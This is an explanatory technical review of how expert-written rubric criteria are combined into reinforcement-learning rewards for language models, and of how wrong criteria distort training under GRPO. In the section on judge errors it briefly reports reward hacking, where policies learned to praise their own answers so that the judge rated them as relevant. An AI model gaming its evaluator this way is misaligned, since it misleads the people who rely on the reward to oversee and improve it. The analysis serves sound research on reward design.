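# Combining rubric criteria into a reward when some of them may be wrong

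## How an expert's rubric becomes a reward, and how a criterion can be wrong

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and making the higher-scoring kinds more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by running code against tests or comparing a math answer with an answer key. Medical advice, legal analysis and investment research have no such checker, and two good answers to the same question may have little wording in common, so developers have turned to rubrics for these open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, typically written by a specialist, with points assigned to each criterion according to its importance. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The points for those criteria add up to the reward used to train the first model, which is called the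 policy.

An expert may mistakenly write a criterion that awards points for a false claim or for advice that harms the patient, and training then pushes the policy towards that claim or advice. Often nobody knows which criterion is wrong. Several methods change how the criteria are combined so that an unidentified error does less damage, though each also weakens some correct criteria. They weight criteria by how many experts agree, drop those with little agreement, cap the points any one criterion can award, or estimate error rates statistically.

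### From criteria to a number

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, uses a typical procedure. An expert writes a prompt and then 10 to 30 criteria for it, each covering one point that a reader can judge yes or no. For each criterion, the expert picks one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. The scale runs from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Negative points mark something that a good response would not contain. For example, one negative criterion is that the response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question.

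The judge then returns a verdict on each criterion, 1 for yes and 0 for no. With $w_i$ for the points of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ for the verdict on it, the usual reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,v_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The numerator adds the points of every criterion that the response meets, including negative ones. The denominator adds only the positive points available, so a response that earns all of them and triggers no penalty gets 1. Dividing makes a rubric of ten criteria comparable with one of thirty. Clipping replaces scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1.

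Clipping negative scores to 0 loses information. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 6 and 4 and a negative one worth −8. A response that meets the first criterion and triggers the penalty scores (6 − 8)/10 = −0.2, and a response that only triggers the penalty scores −0.8. After clipping, both score 0, although the first is better. Akyürek and colleagues clip only the average over all prompts, which is harmless for ranking finished models. The training formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) clips every response separately, where the loss matters more because the training algorithm learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

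A rubric can avoid negative points by phrasing pitfalls positively. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rubrics as Rewards* with criteria such as "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns points for avoiding the fault. They set the points for each of four labels by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Rewording a penalty positively adds its points to the denominator for every response, and to the numerator for responses that avoid the fault. The order of the responses stays the same, the gaps between them shrink, and no total falls below zero. In the small example above, the two responses would still get different scores, 6/18 and 0.

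Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall in their tests, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. But a single rating provides no separate verdicts to discount, cap or compare, so guarding against individual wrong criteria requires the explicit sum.

Adding up points has a weakness even when every criterion is right, because a policy can make up for points lost on one criterion by gaining them on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this effect in a small policy trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-consensus criteria held out from training. When the same criteria, with identical wording,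 earned points only if all those in a group were met, the policy recovered about a third of that loss. A model did all the scoring, so these results are not clinicians' judgments. Still, a policy's decline when trained on a rubric is weak evidence that the rubric contains a wrong criterion.

### A parent's question about peanut

Suppose a parent asks when to give peanut to an infant with eczema, and a specialist writes five criteria for grading the answer. The fourth repeats advice that paediatric organisations once gave and later reversed.

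| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: says that severe eczema or egg allergy raises the risk | 5 | meets | meets |
| C2: advises medical evaluation first | 4 | meets | meets |
| C3: warns against whole nuts | 3 | meets | meets |
| C4: advises waiting until age three | 5 | fails | meets |
| C5: says to keep giving peanut regularly once introduced | 3 | meets | fails |
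| Reward | 20 in all | 15/20 = 0.75 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

Response A is better because it gives the three warnings and the right advice on continuing, and does not tell the parent to wait. But the plain sum puts B ahead by 0.10 because one of the five criteria, C4, is wrong. If the author had known that waiting does harm, C4 would carry −5, the positive points would total 15, and the rewards would be 15/15 = 1.00 for A and (12 − 5)/15 = 0.47 for B, putting A ahead by 0.53.

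### Wrong criteria, wrong points and judge error

In the peanut rubric, the judge read both responses correctly, and the error was in C4. Other rubrics fail in other places and need different remedies. Let $w_i^*$ be the points that a fully informed author would give criterion $i$, and let $v_i^*$ be a perfect judge's verdict on it.

A criterion is wrong when it does not track quality. If $w_i^*$ is zero, the criterion is irrelevant, and meeting it does not improve the response. If $w_i^*$ and $w_i$ have opposite signs, the criterion is reversed, and meeting it makes the response worse. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of both from finance, where three analysts compared expert rubrics with automatically generated ones. All three objected that the expert rubric for a query about the number of employees at US Steel gave credit for facts the query did not request.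 Another expert rubric stated that revenue fell in two of Intel's business segments in 2024, when it grew in both, so a policy can earn the points for that criterion only by stating something false.

A criterion's points are wrong when they have the right sign but the wrong size. Outside checks on size are hard to find. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark that derives its rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for ranking some elements above others without a transparent rationale. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the effect of wrongly sized points by editing an untrained model's answers on 300 clinical cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward about eight times as much as deleting the critical recommendation lowered it. Experts may not share a standard for the right size. One of Lee and colleagues' analysts wanted points to reflect importance, and complained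 that an answer that stopped halfway and was useless to the client still got half the points. Another wanted credit for each step of a calculation, so that a single mistake would not forfeit the credit for the other steps.

Judge error is a wrong verdict, $v_i \neq v_i^*$, on a criterion that may be good. Researchers measure it by comparing the judge with people. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, reports that its judge matched a human reference on 310 of 330 criteria, or 93.9%, though one of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements within that reference after the review. Akyürek and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Their chosen judge scored 0.60 against experts, and the experts scored 0.59 against each other, so whether a verdict counts as wrong depends partly on which expert it is compared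 with.

A better judge fixes only the last of these faults. It makes a reversed criterion worse, because it detects the harmful advice more reliably and rewards it each time. Lowering the reversed criterion's points reduces the harm, and setting them to zero stops the criterion from rewarding the advice, but the advice still doesn't get the penalty it should.

Whether a criterion is right can also depend on where the reader lives. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where emergency numbers, approved drugs and blood-pressure stages differ from those in the original rubrics. For the criteria that changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped between plain machine translation and the adapted wording, compared with 7.3% from the noise of grading twice. Some criteria that were correct in the country they were written for had penalized advice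 that was appropriate in Japan.

### How often experts get a criterion wrong

Most criteria never get a formal second opinion. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that most HealthBench criteria were each written by one physician for one conversation. Only 34 criteria recur across conversations, and each of these applies to a conversation only if at least two thirds of the clinicians agreed that it was relevant.

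The largest check on finished expert rubrics comes from Akyürek and colleagues. After a second expert had reviewed and edited each rubric, an independent expert judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. (The DoGBench judge's identical percentage is a coincidence and concerns verdicts rather than criteria.) The remaining 6.1% includes clumsy or marginal criteria as well as false ones, so it overstates the share that would mislead a policy, but it also misses any error that both experts believe. The median rubric has 16 criteria in finance and 17 in law, so if disagreements were independent, nearly two in three rubrics of that length would contain at least one disputed criterion. Real disagreements probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would lower that share.

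Hisada and colleagues found almost the same rate with a different method. Two physicians who had not worked on a case reviewed its criteria without knowing where each had come from, and both passed 93.6% of them. A specialist had selected most of these criteria from a model's adaptations, so the figure does not directly measure the quality of criteria that experts write themselves. Flags were more common, at 14.1%, among criteria that the specialist had kept as plain translations. Some of those flags concern the translation, but the team traced about a third of all flagged items to HealthBench's own criteria. The problems included contradictions, doubtful medical content and points with the wrong sign, which make a criterion reversed in the strict sense.

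Fewer studies count errors against an outside standard. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark built on clinicians' own chats, with clinical guidelines. They used a model to classify the criteria and checked the classifications by hand. Guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28 (2.5%) and did not cover 67; most of the rest were not clinical. Their paper argues that guidelines are themselves human syntheses and an imperfect stand-in for what happens to patients, so the 2.5% is not a final error rate. A criterion may contradict a guideline because the guideline is out of date, or agree with it and share its mistake.

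The most concrete evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who confirmed errors in three of a small sample of 45 expert rubrics from three finance benchmarks. One was the Intel rubric. Another, for Shake Shack, included two kinds of expense in a profit measure that excludes both, and the third, for Tesla, gave a third-quarter sales figure as the fourth quarter's. This counts rubrics with at least one error, so it is not comparable to an error rate per criterion. It is better treated as a minimum, because the team had found two of the errors before the review began and found the third only because an analyst noticed that the numbers did not reconcile. The team also had a reason to look for faults, because it was testing its own rubric generator against these rubrics, but anyone with the company filings can check the errors.

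Two of the three analysts named all three errors in those rubrics. The third named none, and on Shake Shack preferred the faulty expert rubric because of its weighting. The two who caught the errors had been looking up figures with a search-equipped assistant, one on every query and the other on most, while the third had not used it. Three people are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if experienced readers, working from memory, tend to judge whether a criterion looks sensible and miss a plausible false number.

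In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft 7,034 sets of rubric criteria. One physician flagged and corrected faults in each set, a second audited the result, and the set went back for another round unless both agreed. They agreed on 75.3% of the sets in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third. Because the first physician had already corrected the sets, the 75.3% measures how often the second accepted a colleague's revision of a whole set, not how many faults the drafts contained. It also can't tell us how often expert-written rubrics are wrong, because experts did not write the drafts. The drafting step also hid some disagreement among physicians. The model wrote each draft to fit whichever of two answers most of three physicians preferred, and in 44.8% of cases the physicians had split two to one.

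A competent colleague objects to about six in a hundred expert criteria, and perhaps two or three in a hundred contradict a published standard. These rates come from particular benchmarks after their own quality control, and a rubric written in a hurry could easily have more errors. The rates also exclude errors that the author and reviewer share.

### Two ways five experts might vote

When nobody can check a criterion against the world, the easiest way to get more evidence is to ask more experts. An endorsement is one expert's vote that a criterion is correct and belongs in the rubric. It is separate from the criterion's points, which represent how much the criterion matters if it is correct. Suppose five experts vote on the peanut rubric. The two voting patterns below are invented.

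| Pattern | C1, C2 and C3 | C4 (reversed) | C5 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested error | 5 votes each | 2 votes | 4 votes |
| Shared error | 5 votes each | 4 votes | 2 votes |

In the contested error, three of the five experts know that the advice to wait is out of date and withhold their votes from C4, so the wrong criterion gets the fewest votes. In the shared error, four experts still hold the older view and endorse C4, while the correct advice to keep giving peanut gets only two votes. Someone who sees only the tallies and doesn't already know the medicine can't tell the two cases apart, because both have three criteria with five votes, one with four and one with two.

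## How a wrong criterion affects training

A rule that relies on the tallies would protect the policy from the contested error but make the shared error worse. Any rule for handling uncertain criteria can weaken a correct criterion as easily as a wrong one, so a fair comparison of rules has to count both effects.

### Damage and lost signal

Damage is the extra reward that wrong criteria give a worse response over a better one. Lost signal is the extra reward that right criteria would have given the better response if a protective method hadn't removed or reduced it. The peanut rubric has 20 points in total. C4 wrongly gives response B 5 points that A doesn't get, so the damage is 0.25. C5 correctly gives A 3 points that B doesn't get, which is worth 0.15, so B leads by 0.10 under the plain sum. Deleting C4 alone removes the damage without losing any signal. Deleting both criteria also removes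 the damage, but it leaves A and B tied because C5's 0.15 is lost.

The simplest measure is the reward gap, which is the better response's reward minus the worse one's. Under the plain sum, the gap for A and B is −0.10. Computing the gap requires knowing which response is better, which is often unknown.

Counting ties does not require such knowledge. Training compares the responses in a response group, which are those the policy produces for one prompt in one training step. The policy learns nothing about the difference between two responses with equal rewards. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that a plain weighted sum tied 5.8% of pairs on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts, in groups of eight responses. If a method meant to protect against wrong criteria raises that share, it is discarding distinctions. But a low share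 is only weak evidence that the method works, because a wrong criterion also breaks ties.

A third measure looks at the update itself. Each response has an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of its group, which sets how strongly training moves the policy towards or away from it. With $A_j$ for the advantage of response $j$ and $A_j^*$ for the advantage it would have without errors, the cosine between the two sets is

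$$\cos(A,A^*)=\frac{\sum_j A_j A_j^*}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (A_j^*)^2}}$$

The cosine between the update computed with errors and the correct update is 1 if the errors leave its direction unchanged, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Yazdani and colleagues corrupted verdicts on a fixed 30% of the criteria and scored responses by the share of criteria they met. On medical prompts, the cosine fell to 0.69 at the mildest of three corruption levels and to 0.31 at the strongest. On their other three datasets, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 at the mildest level. They were simulating judge error, but flipping every verdict on a criterion changes the differences between responses exactly as reversing the sign of its points would, so the results are also a rough guide to the effect of reversed criteria.

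### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some errors shrink when a reward combines many criteria. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derive by how much. Suppose the judge's score on each criterion is the right score plus a random error $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, independent of the errors on other criteria. Let $\alpha_i = w_i/\sum_k w_k$ be criterion $i$'s share of the points. The error in the reward is $\sum_i \alpha_i \xi_i$, and because variances of independent errors add,

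$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\xi_i\Big)=\tau^2\sum_i\alpha_i^2=\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. When all criteria have equal points, it equals the number of criteria. Sixteen equal criteria therefore cut the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter of a single criterion's. The peanut rubric's points of 5, 4, 3, 5 and 3 give an effective number of 400/84, or about 4.8. If one criterion held 16 of the 20 points and the other four held one each, the effective number would drop to about 1.5, and the standard deviation of the noise would be about 80% of a single criterion's.

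Errors in yes-or-no verdicts don't quite fit the assumption of mean zero, because a wrong verdict on a criterion that the response meets can only lower the score. The conclusion still mostly holds. If all points are positive and the judge flips each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, a response whose reward should be $R$ gets $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)R$ on average. All gaps between average rewards shrink by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, so the order stays correct as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

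Bhattarai and colleagues add that systematic or correlated errors do not average out. Results in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much this may matter. They trained the same small policy with several judges, using RuscaRL, a method that shows the policy parts of the rubric early in training and then gradually withdraws them. Two of the judges agreed equally well with human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.74), but the policies trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6 on a held-out set of HealthBench conversations. The judge that produced the lower-scoring policy may have repeatedly made errors on the same kinds of response, although the judges differed in other ways too.

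A wrong criterion is a systematic error. C4 adds 0.25 to every response that advises waiting, so sampling 800 responses instead of eight only measures the wrong preference more precisely. Repeating the prompt doesn't help either. Zhou and colleagues' training makes five passes over the data, and a wrong criterion could push the policy in the same direction on each pass.

A wrong criterion does more harm when the same error recurs in rubrics for other prompts, because the effects accumulate. If one rubric contains outdated advice on peanut and another misstates a company's revenue, each mostly affects answers to its own question, and there is no reason to expect any more general habits they encourage to reinforce each other. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives an example of an error that can recur, a rubric based on a literal reading of "improve my Spanish" that rewards lists of beginner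 vocabulary. Training on rubrics like this would teach the policy to follow the surface wording of requests in general. To prevent this, the paper's rubric writers read several responses and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. Applying HealthBench criteria in Japan could have a similar effect, since every rubric that assumes American emergency numbers or drug approvals would reinforce the same error.

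When a judge repeatedly makes the same error, a policy can learn a habit that exploits it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the following advice is the most relevant. The praise often convinced the judge that the advice was relevant, and it became a general style because it worked on many prompts.

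### Why lowering a criterion's points may not help

An obvious precaution is to give a doubtful criterion fewer points. Whether this works depends on how training turns rewards into updates. The most common algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict what reward to expect, and GRPO uses the average of the response group instead. The advantage of response $j$ is

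$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any criterion on which every response gets the same verdict, because that criterion adds the same amount to each reward. Such a criterion is either saturated, meaning every response meets it, or met by none. *RuACT* (2026), a method for recovering guidance from these criteria, calls both kinds inactive and notes that changing how many points they are worth cannot make them affect the advantages.

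Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious consequence. Suppose only one criterion still varies in the group. Let $\alpha$ be its share of the points, $p$ the fraction of responses that meet it, and $c$ the constant reward from everything else. Then $R_j=c+\alpha v_j$, the mean is $c+\alpha p$, and the standard deviation is $\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$A_j=\frac{(c+\alpha v_j)-(c+\alpha p)}{\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{v_j-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

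The share $\alpha$ cancels, so if C4 is the only criterion that varies, it produces the same update whether it carries 5 points or 0.05. Assigning it few points therefore gives no protection if it is wrong. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation inexact, but Bhattarai and colleagues set that constant to $10^{-8}$, far below any gap that ordinary points produce.

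The effect is stronger in a group of two, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward gap, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. For A at 0.75 and B at 0.85, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so B gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1. They would get the same advantages if the gap were 0.001. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ gives 0.71 instead of 1, whatever the gap.) Cutting C4 from 5 points to 4 therefore changes nothing for this pair, but cutting it below 3, the points on C5, swaps the two advantages.

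In larger groups, lowering a wrong criterion's points does help, but only while other criteria also vary. In an example group of eight, every response meets C1, C2 and C3. Four responses advise waiting and four don't, and two in each set of four say to keep giving peanut once it has been introduced. The table shows how much meeting or failing each criterion changes a response's advantage. It also shows the cosine similarity between the resulting advantages and the correct ones, which treat C4 as worth −5.

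| Points on C4 | C4 moves the advantage by | C5 moves it by | Cosine | C4 moves it by, once all meet C5 | Cosine, once all meet C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.86 | ±0.51 | −0.47 | ±1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | ±0.32 | ±0.95 | 0.22 | ±1.00 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | ±1.00 | 0.51 | 0 (all tied) | 0 |

Cutting C4, the wrong criterion, to one point turns a harmful update into a mildly useful one. But once the policy learns to meet C5 and C5 becomes saturated, C4 alone determines the update, with the same effect as if its points had not been cut. Only setting C4 to zero prevents this, and the group then provides no training signal.

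### Training without the division

Several variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the best-known ones. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so A and B get −0.05 and +0.05. When C4 alone varies, the advantages are $\alpha(v_j-p)$, which are proportional to C4's share of the reward. DAPO discards groups whose responses all score the same, but that wouldn't help here, because a group in which only a wrong criterion varies has unequal scores.

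Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, illustrates the difference with a group of eight responses in which one is ahead. However small the lead, ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if it alone had succeeded completely. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves the size of the lead, so a group with small differences contributes less to the update.

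Leaving out the division also makes the advantages smaller overall. For yes-or-no rewards with one success in the group, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that they shrink by a factor of nearly three in groups of eight and up to about ten in groups of 64 to 128. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely compensates for a uniform reduction in the size of updates. Lowering a doubtful criterion's points still has an effect because it changes the relative size of different groups' updates, which Adam does not even out.

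Rezaei and colleagues prove a bound for rubrics that omit some of the true criteria. The error in the undivided gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, is at most the total points of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. The same proof covers wrong criteria if we replace the missing points with $|w_i-w_i^*|$, the difference between the given and correct points. Both kinds of error are then on the same scale, so leaving a reversed criterion at +5 when it should be −5 can shift the gradient by up to twice as much as deleting a correct criterion worth 5. The actual shift may be smaller, and an inactive criterion causes none in that step.

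The division can also amplify judge error. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge score the same responses three times and found that 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, a group of eight responses scored on ten criteria has 80 verdicts, of which about one would differ. If the responses are otherwise equal, that verdict decides the update. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained as agents, proves a related result for sampling noise. It shows that, with the division, the squared error of a prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

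In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), omitting the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a noisy model of human preferences. It made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. These results support the arithmetic, but the experiment did not use a rubric with criteria known to be wrong. Omitting the division also does not change the sign of the error, so the policy still moves towards the wrong advice, but more slowly.

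### How often criteria stop varying

Inactive criteria are common. *RuACT* followed Qwen3-4B, a small open model, through GRPO training on medical prompts and recorded 122,768 observations, each of one criterion in one response group. In 35.69% of them every response met the criterion, and in 25.19% none did, so 60.88% were inactive. Three quarters of the groups contained both kinds.

Yazdani and colleagues found similar results across four datasets and three policies. The judge gave every response in the group the same verdict on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy. For Qwen3.5-4B on medical prompts, the share was 60.5%, almost exactly the same as in *RuACT*.

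A criterion with a modest share of a rubric's points can therefore dominate an update. C4 holds 25% of the peanut rubric's points, but if it varies while only 39% of the other 15 points do, it holds about 46% of the points that vary. If criteria became inactive independently, C4 would vary alone about one time in seven. In a rubric of ten criteria, the figure would be about one time in a hundred. The real rates are probably higher, because an easy prompt tends to saturate many criteria together.

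A wrong criterion can also be inactive. C4 has no effect if no response ever advises waiting until age three. But further sampling can activate such a criterion. *RuACT* sampled 64 more responses for criteria that none of eight responses had met, and in 21% of cases at least one response then met the criterion. Writing the criterion into the prompt worked far better, raising the rate at which responses met it from 1.13% to 91.25% in a test of 100 prompt-criterion pairs. Methods that show the policy its rubric during training could therefore activate wrong criteria that would otherwise have stayed harmless. Once every response meets a reversed criterion, the policy always gives the bad advice, and nothing in the advantages reveals it.

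### When the policy knows more than the author

A wrong criterion does the most harm to a policy that already gives good answers. If the policy satisfies C1, C2, C3 and C5 in every response but advises waiting in only one out of eight, the four right criteria don't distinguish between the responses, and the one with the outdated advice gets the only positive advantage. A weaker policy that often omits the allergy risk or the warning about whole nuts would learn something useful from the same rubric, and C4 would be only one of several criteria affecting its advantages. The weaker policy may also advise waiting already, in which case it has no correct advice to unlearn.

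The evidence that a wrong criterion matters more for a stronger policy is indirect. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, Qwen3.5-4B had a higher share of unanimous verdicts than the smaller Qwen3.5-2B on all four datasets, for example 69.3% against 52.3% on science prompts, so the stronger policy left fewer criteria to outweigh a wrong one. The benefit of good rubrics also shrinks as the starting point improves. Zhou and colleagues' plain rubric training raised HealthBench scores by 28.6 points from 23.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 9.4 from 40.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and by 6.4 from 46.9 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Nothing suggests that the harm from a wrong criterion shrinks in the same way.

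Zhou and colleagues also trained policies to imitate answers from GPT-4.1. This helped the weakest model on most tests and hurt the strongest. On one writing benchmark, the strongest model fell from 78.1 to 66.4, while GPT-4.1 scored 69.0. Imitating a weaker model seems to explain that drop, but it can't explain all the harm, because the strongest model also got worse at creative writing, where GPT-4.1 had been ahead of it.

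In *RuACT*, the share of inactive criteria stayed between about 59% and 61% at the checkpoints shown from its 200 training steps, so a small policy doesn't seem to run out of varying criteria over a short run. This is some evidence against the simplest account of how wrong criteria affect training, in which right criteria saturate one after another until only wrong ones remain. A direct test would train a weak and a strong policy against the same set of wrong criteria.

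### Training on deliberately corrupted rubrics

Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring the damage from wrong criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations using GRPO with the division, eight responses per prompt and Qwen3-32B as the judge. They repeated the training with five corrupted versions of the rubrics. Two versions added criteria written by GPT-4.1, which were vague and subjective in one and logically conflicting in the other. The third deleted a random half of the criteria. The fourth swapped the points of high-scoring and low-scoring criteria, and the fifth reversed the sign of every criterion. The table gives average scores over three runs on HealthBench-500 (500 held-out HealthBench conversations), LLMEval-Med (a separate set of open medical questions) and MedQA (a multiple-choice exam).

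| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Ambiguous criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 | 61.9 |
| Point priorities inverted | 8.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Signs negated | 4.3 | 38.2 | 61.2 |

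The runs varied little, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 on HealthBench-500, so the differences between mild and severe corruption are not chance.

Deleting half the criteria at random still left 69% of the improvement on HealthBench-500 and about 80% on LLMEval-Med. This suggests that rubric criteria overlap a good deal, and that methods that drop doubtful criteria may lose little signal from a few mistaken deletions. These figures are averages over many prompts, though, and deleting the one criterion that covers a critical warning could still matter a great deal for an individual prompt.

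The added criteria did limited harm, as expected when criteria are averaged. Two contradictory criteria with equal points partly cancel, since a response that meets one usually fails the other, and verdicts on vague criteria have a large random component. Reversed signs don't cancel, and they left the policy 19 points below where it started.

The result for inverted priorities is harder to interpret. HealthBench rubrics include criteria with negative points, so swapping the highest values with the lowest could have given positive points to harmful behaviour. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether this happened. If every criterion had kept its sign, the policy would still have earned points only for good behaviour, and a fall to 8.4 would be surprising. The result is therefore weak evidence that wrong priorities alone can do so much damage.

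MedQA scores barely changed in any version, even when the HealthBench-500 score fell to 4.3. The policy had learned to write answers that left out good advice or included bad advice, but it could still pick the right answer from a list about as well as before, so a multiple-choice exam alone would have shown almost none of the damage.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that RuscaRL, their method of showing the policy parts of the rubric, is more robust than plain rubric training. RuscaRL scored higher with every version of the rubrics, but it was already ahead with the original ones. Relative to each method's score with the original rubrics, RuscaRL lost fewer points than plain training when criteria were ambiguous (6.6 against 8.3) and more when they were contradictory (7.1 against 5.2).

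The experiment is a limited guide to the effects of real errors. The policy is a small model from 2024 that had a lot to learn from HealthBench, so wrong criteria probably harmed it less than they would harm a current model. The test used the same kind of rubric and the same judge instructions as the training, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high score therefore partly reflects skill at satisfying HealthBench-style criteria, and any wrong criteria in the test counted as right. Training with the original rubrics added only 8.5 points on LLMEval-Med, compared with 28.6 on HealthBench-500.

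The errors were also synthetic. The severe versions changed every rubric, while reviewers of real expert rubrics object to about 6% of criteria. The milder versions added vague or openly conflicting criteria, and experts rarely make such obvious mistakes. No version reversed one or two plausible criteria in an otherwise sound rubric, so the experiment can't show how much harm an error like C4 would do.

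## What expert agreement shows about a criterion

The rewards and advantages contain no sign that C4 is wrong, so the evidence has to come from experts on the subject. But when developers report that their experts agree, they may mean that the experts think a criterion is correct, that they think it is important, or that they give the same verdict on whether a response meets it. Experts can agree on C4's importance and on whether a response meets it, but disagree on whether it is correct. For example, five paediatricians might all see that response B advises waiting until age three, and all rate the age of introduction as one of the most important points in the answer, while three of them consider the advice harmful.

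### Correct, important and met

The simplest measure of whether experts think a criterion is correct is the share who endorse it. For C4, that share is 40% in the contested error and 80% in the shared error.

Importance has its own measure, the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each expert on a panel says whether an item is essential. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts say yes, the ratio is

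$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. On a panel of five, five votes give 1, four give 0.6, three give 0.2 and two give −0.2. The ratio is a rescaled share of yes votes, so it differs from endorsement only in the question experts are asked. An expert may decline to call a criterion essential because it is false, or because it is true but optional. C3, the warning about whole nuts, could get a low ratio even if every expert thinks it is right, and experts who still believe the old advice would call C4 essential. Anyone who wants a panel to catch wrong criteria should therefore ask about correctness separately.

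The ratio is more useful for checking the points assigned to criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, computed it for 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 12 rubrics every criterion got the same ratio, so the ratios couldn't be used to check the points. In 10 of the other 48, the panel tended to rate criteria with more points as less essential. A language model played all five expert personas on the panel, so the result may partly reflect how that model rates importance. The team also deliberately added faults to rubrics, and the average ratio fell sharply when criteria became easy to game. But their list of nine faults doesn't include factually false criteria, so it's unclear whether such a panel would notice the problem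 with C4.

### Agreement by chance

Two graders who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they read carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $A$ be the observed rate of agreement, and $B$ the rate that would result if each grader kept the same proportion of yes verdicts but handed them out at random. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{A-B}{1-B}$$

The correction for chance agreement can make kappa misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose two physicians judge 100 responses against one criterion and agree on 90. If each says yes to 50 responses, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each says yes to 95, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is −0.05, although they still agree on 90 responses. The low kappa correctly reflects how little information their no verdicts carry, since they never agree that a response fails. But someone who saw only the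 kappa might think they disagreed about most of the responses.

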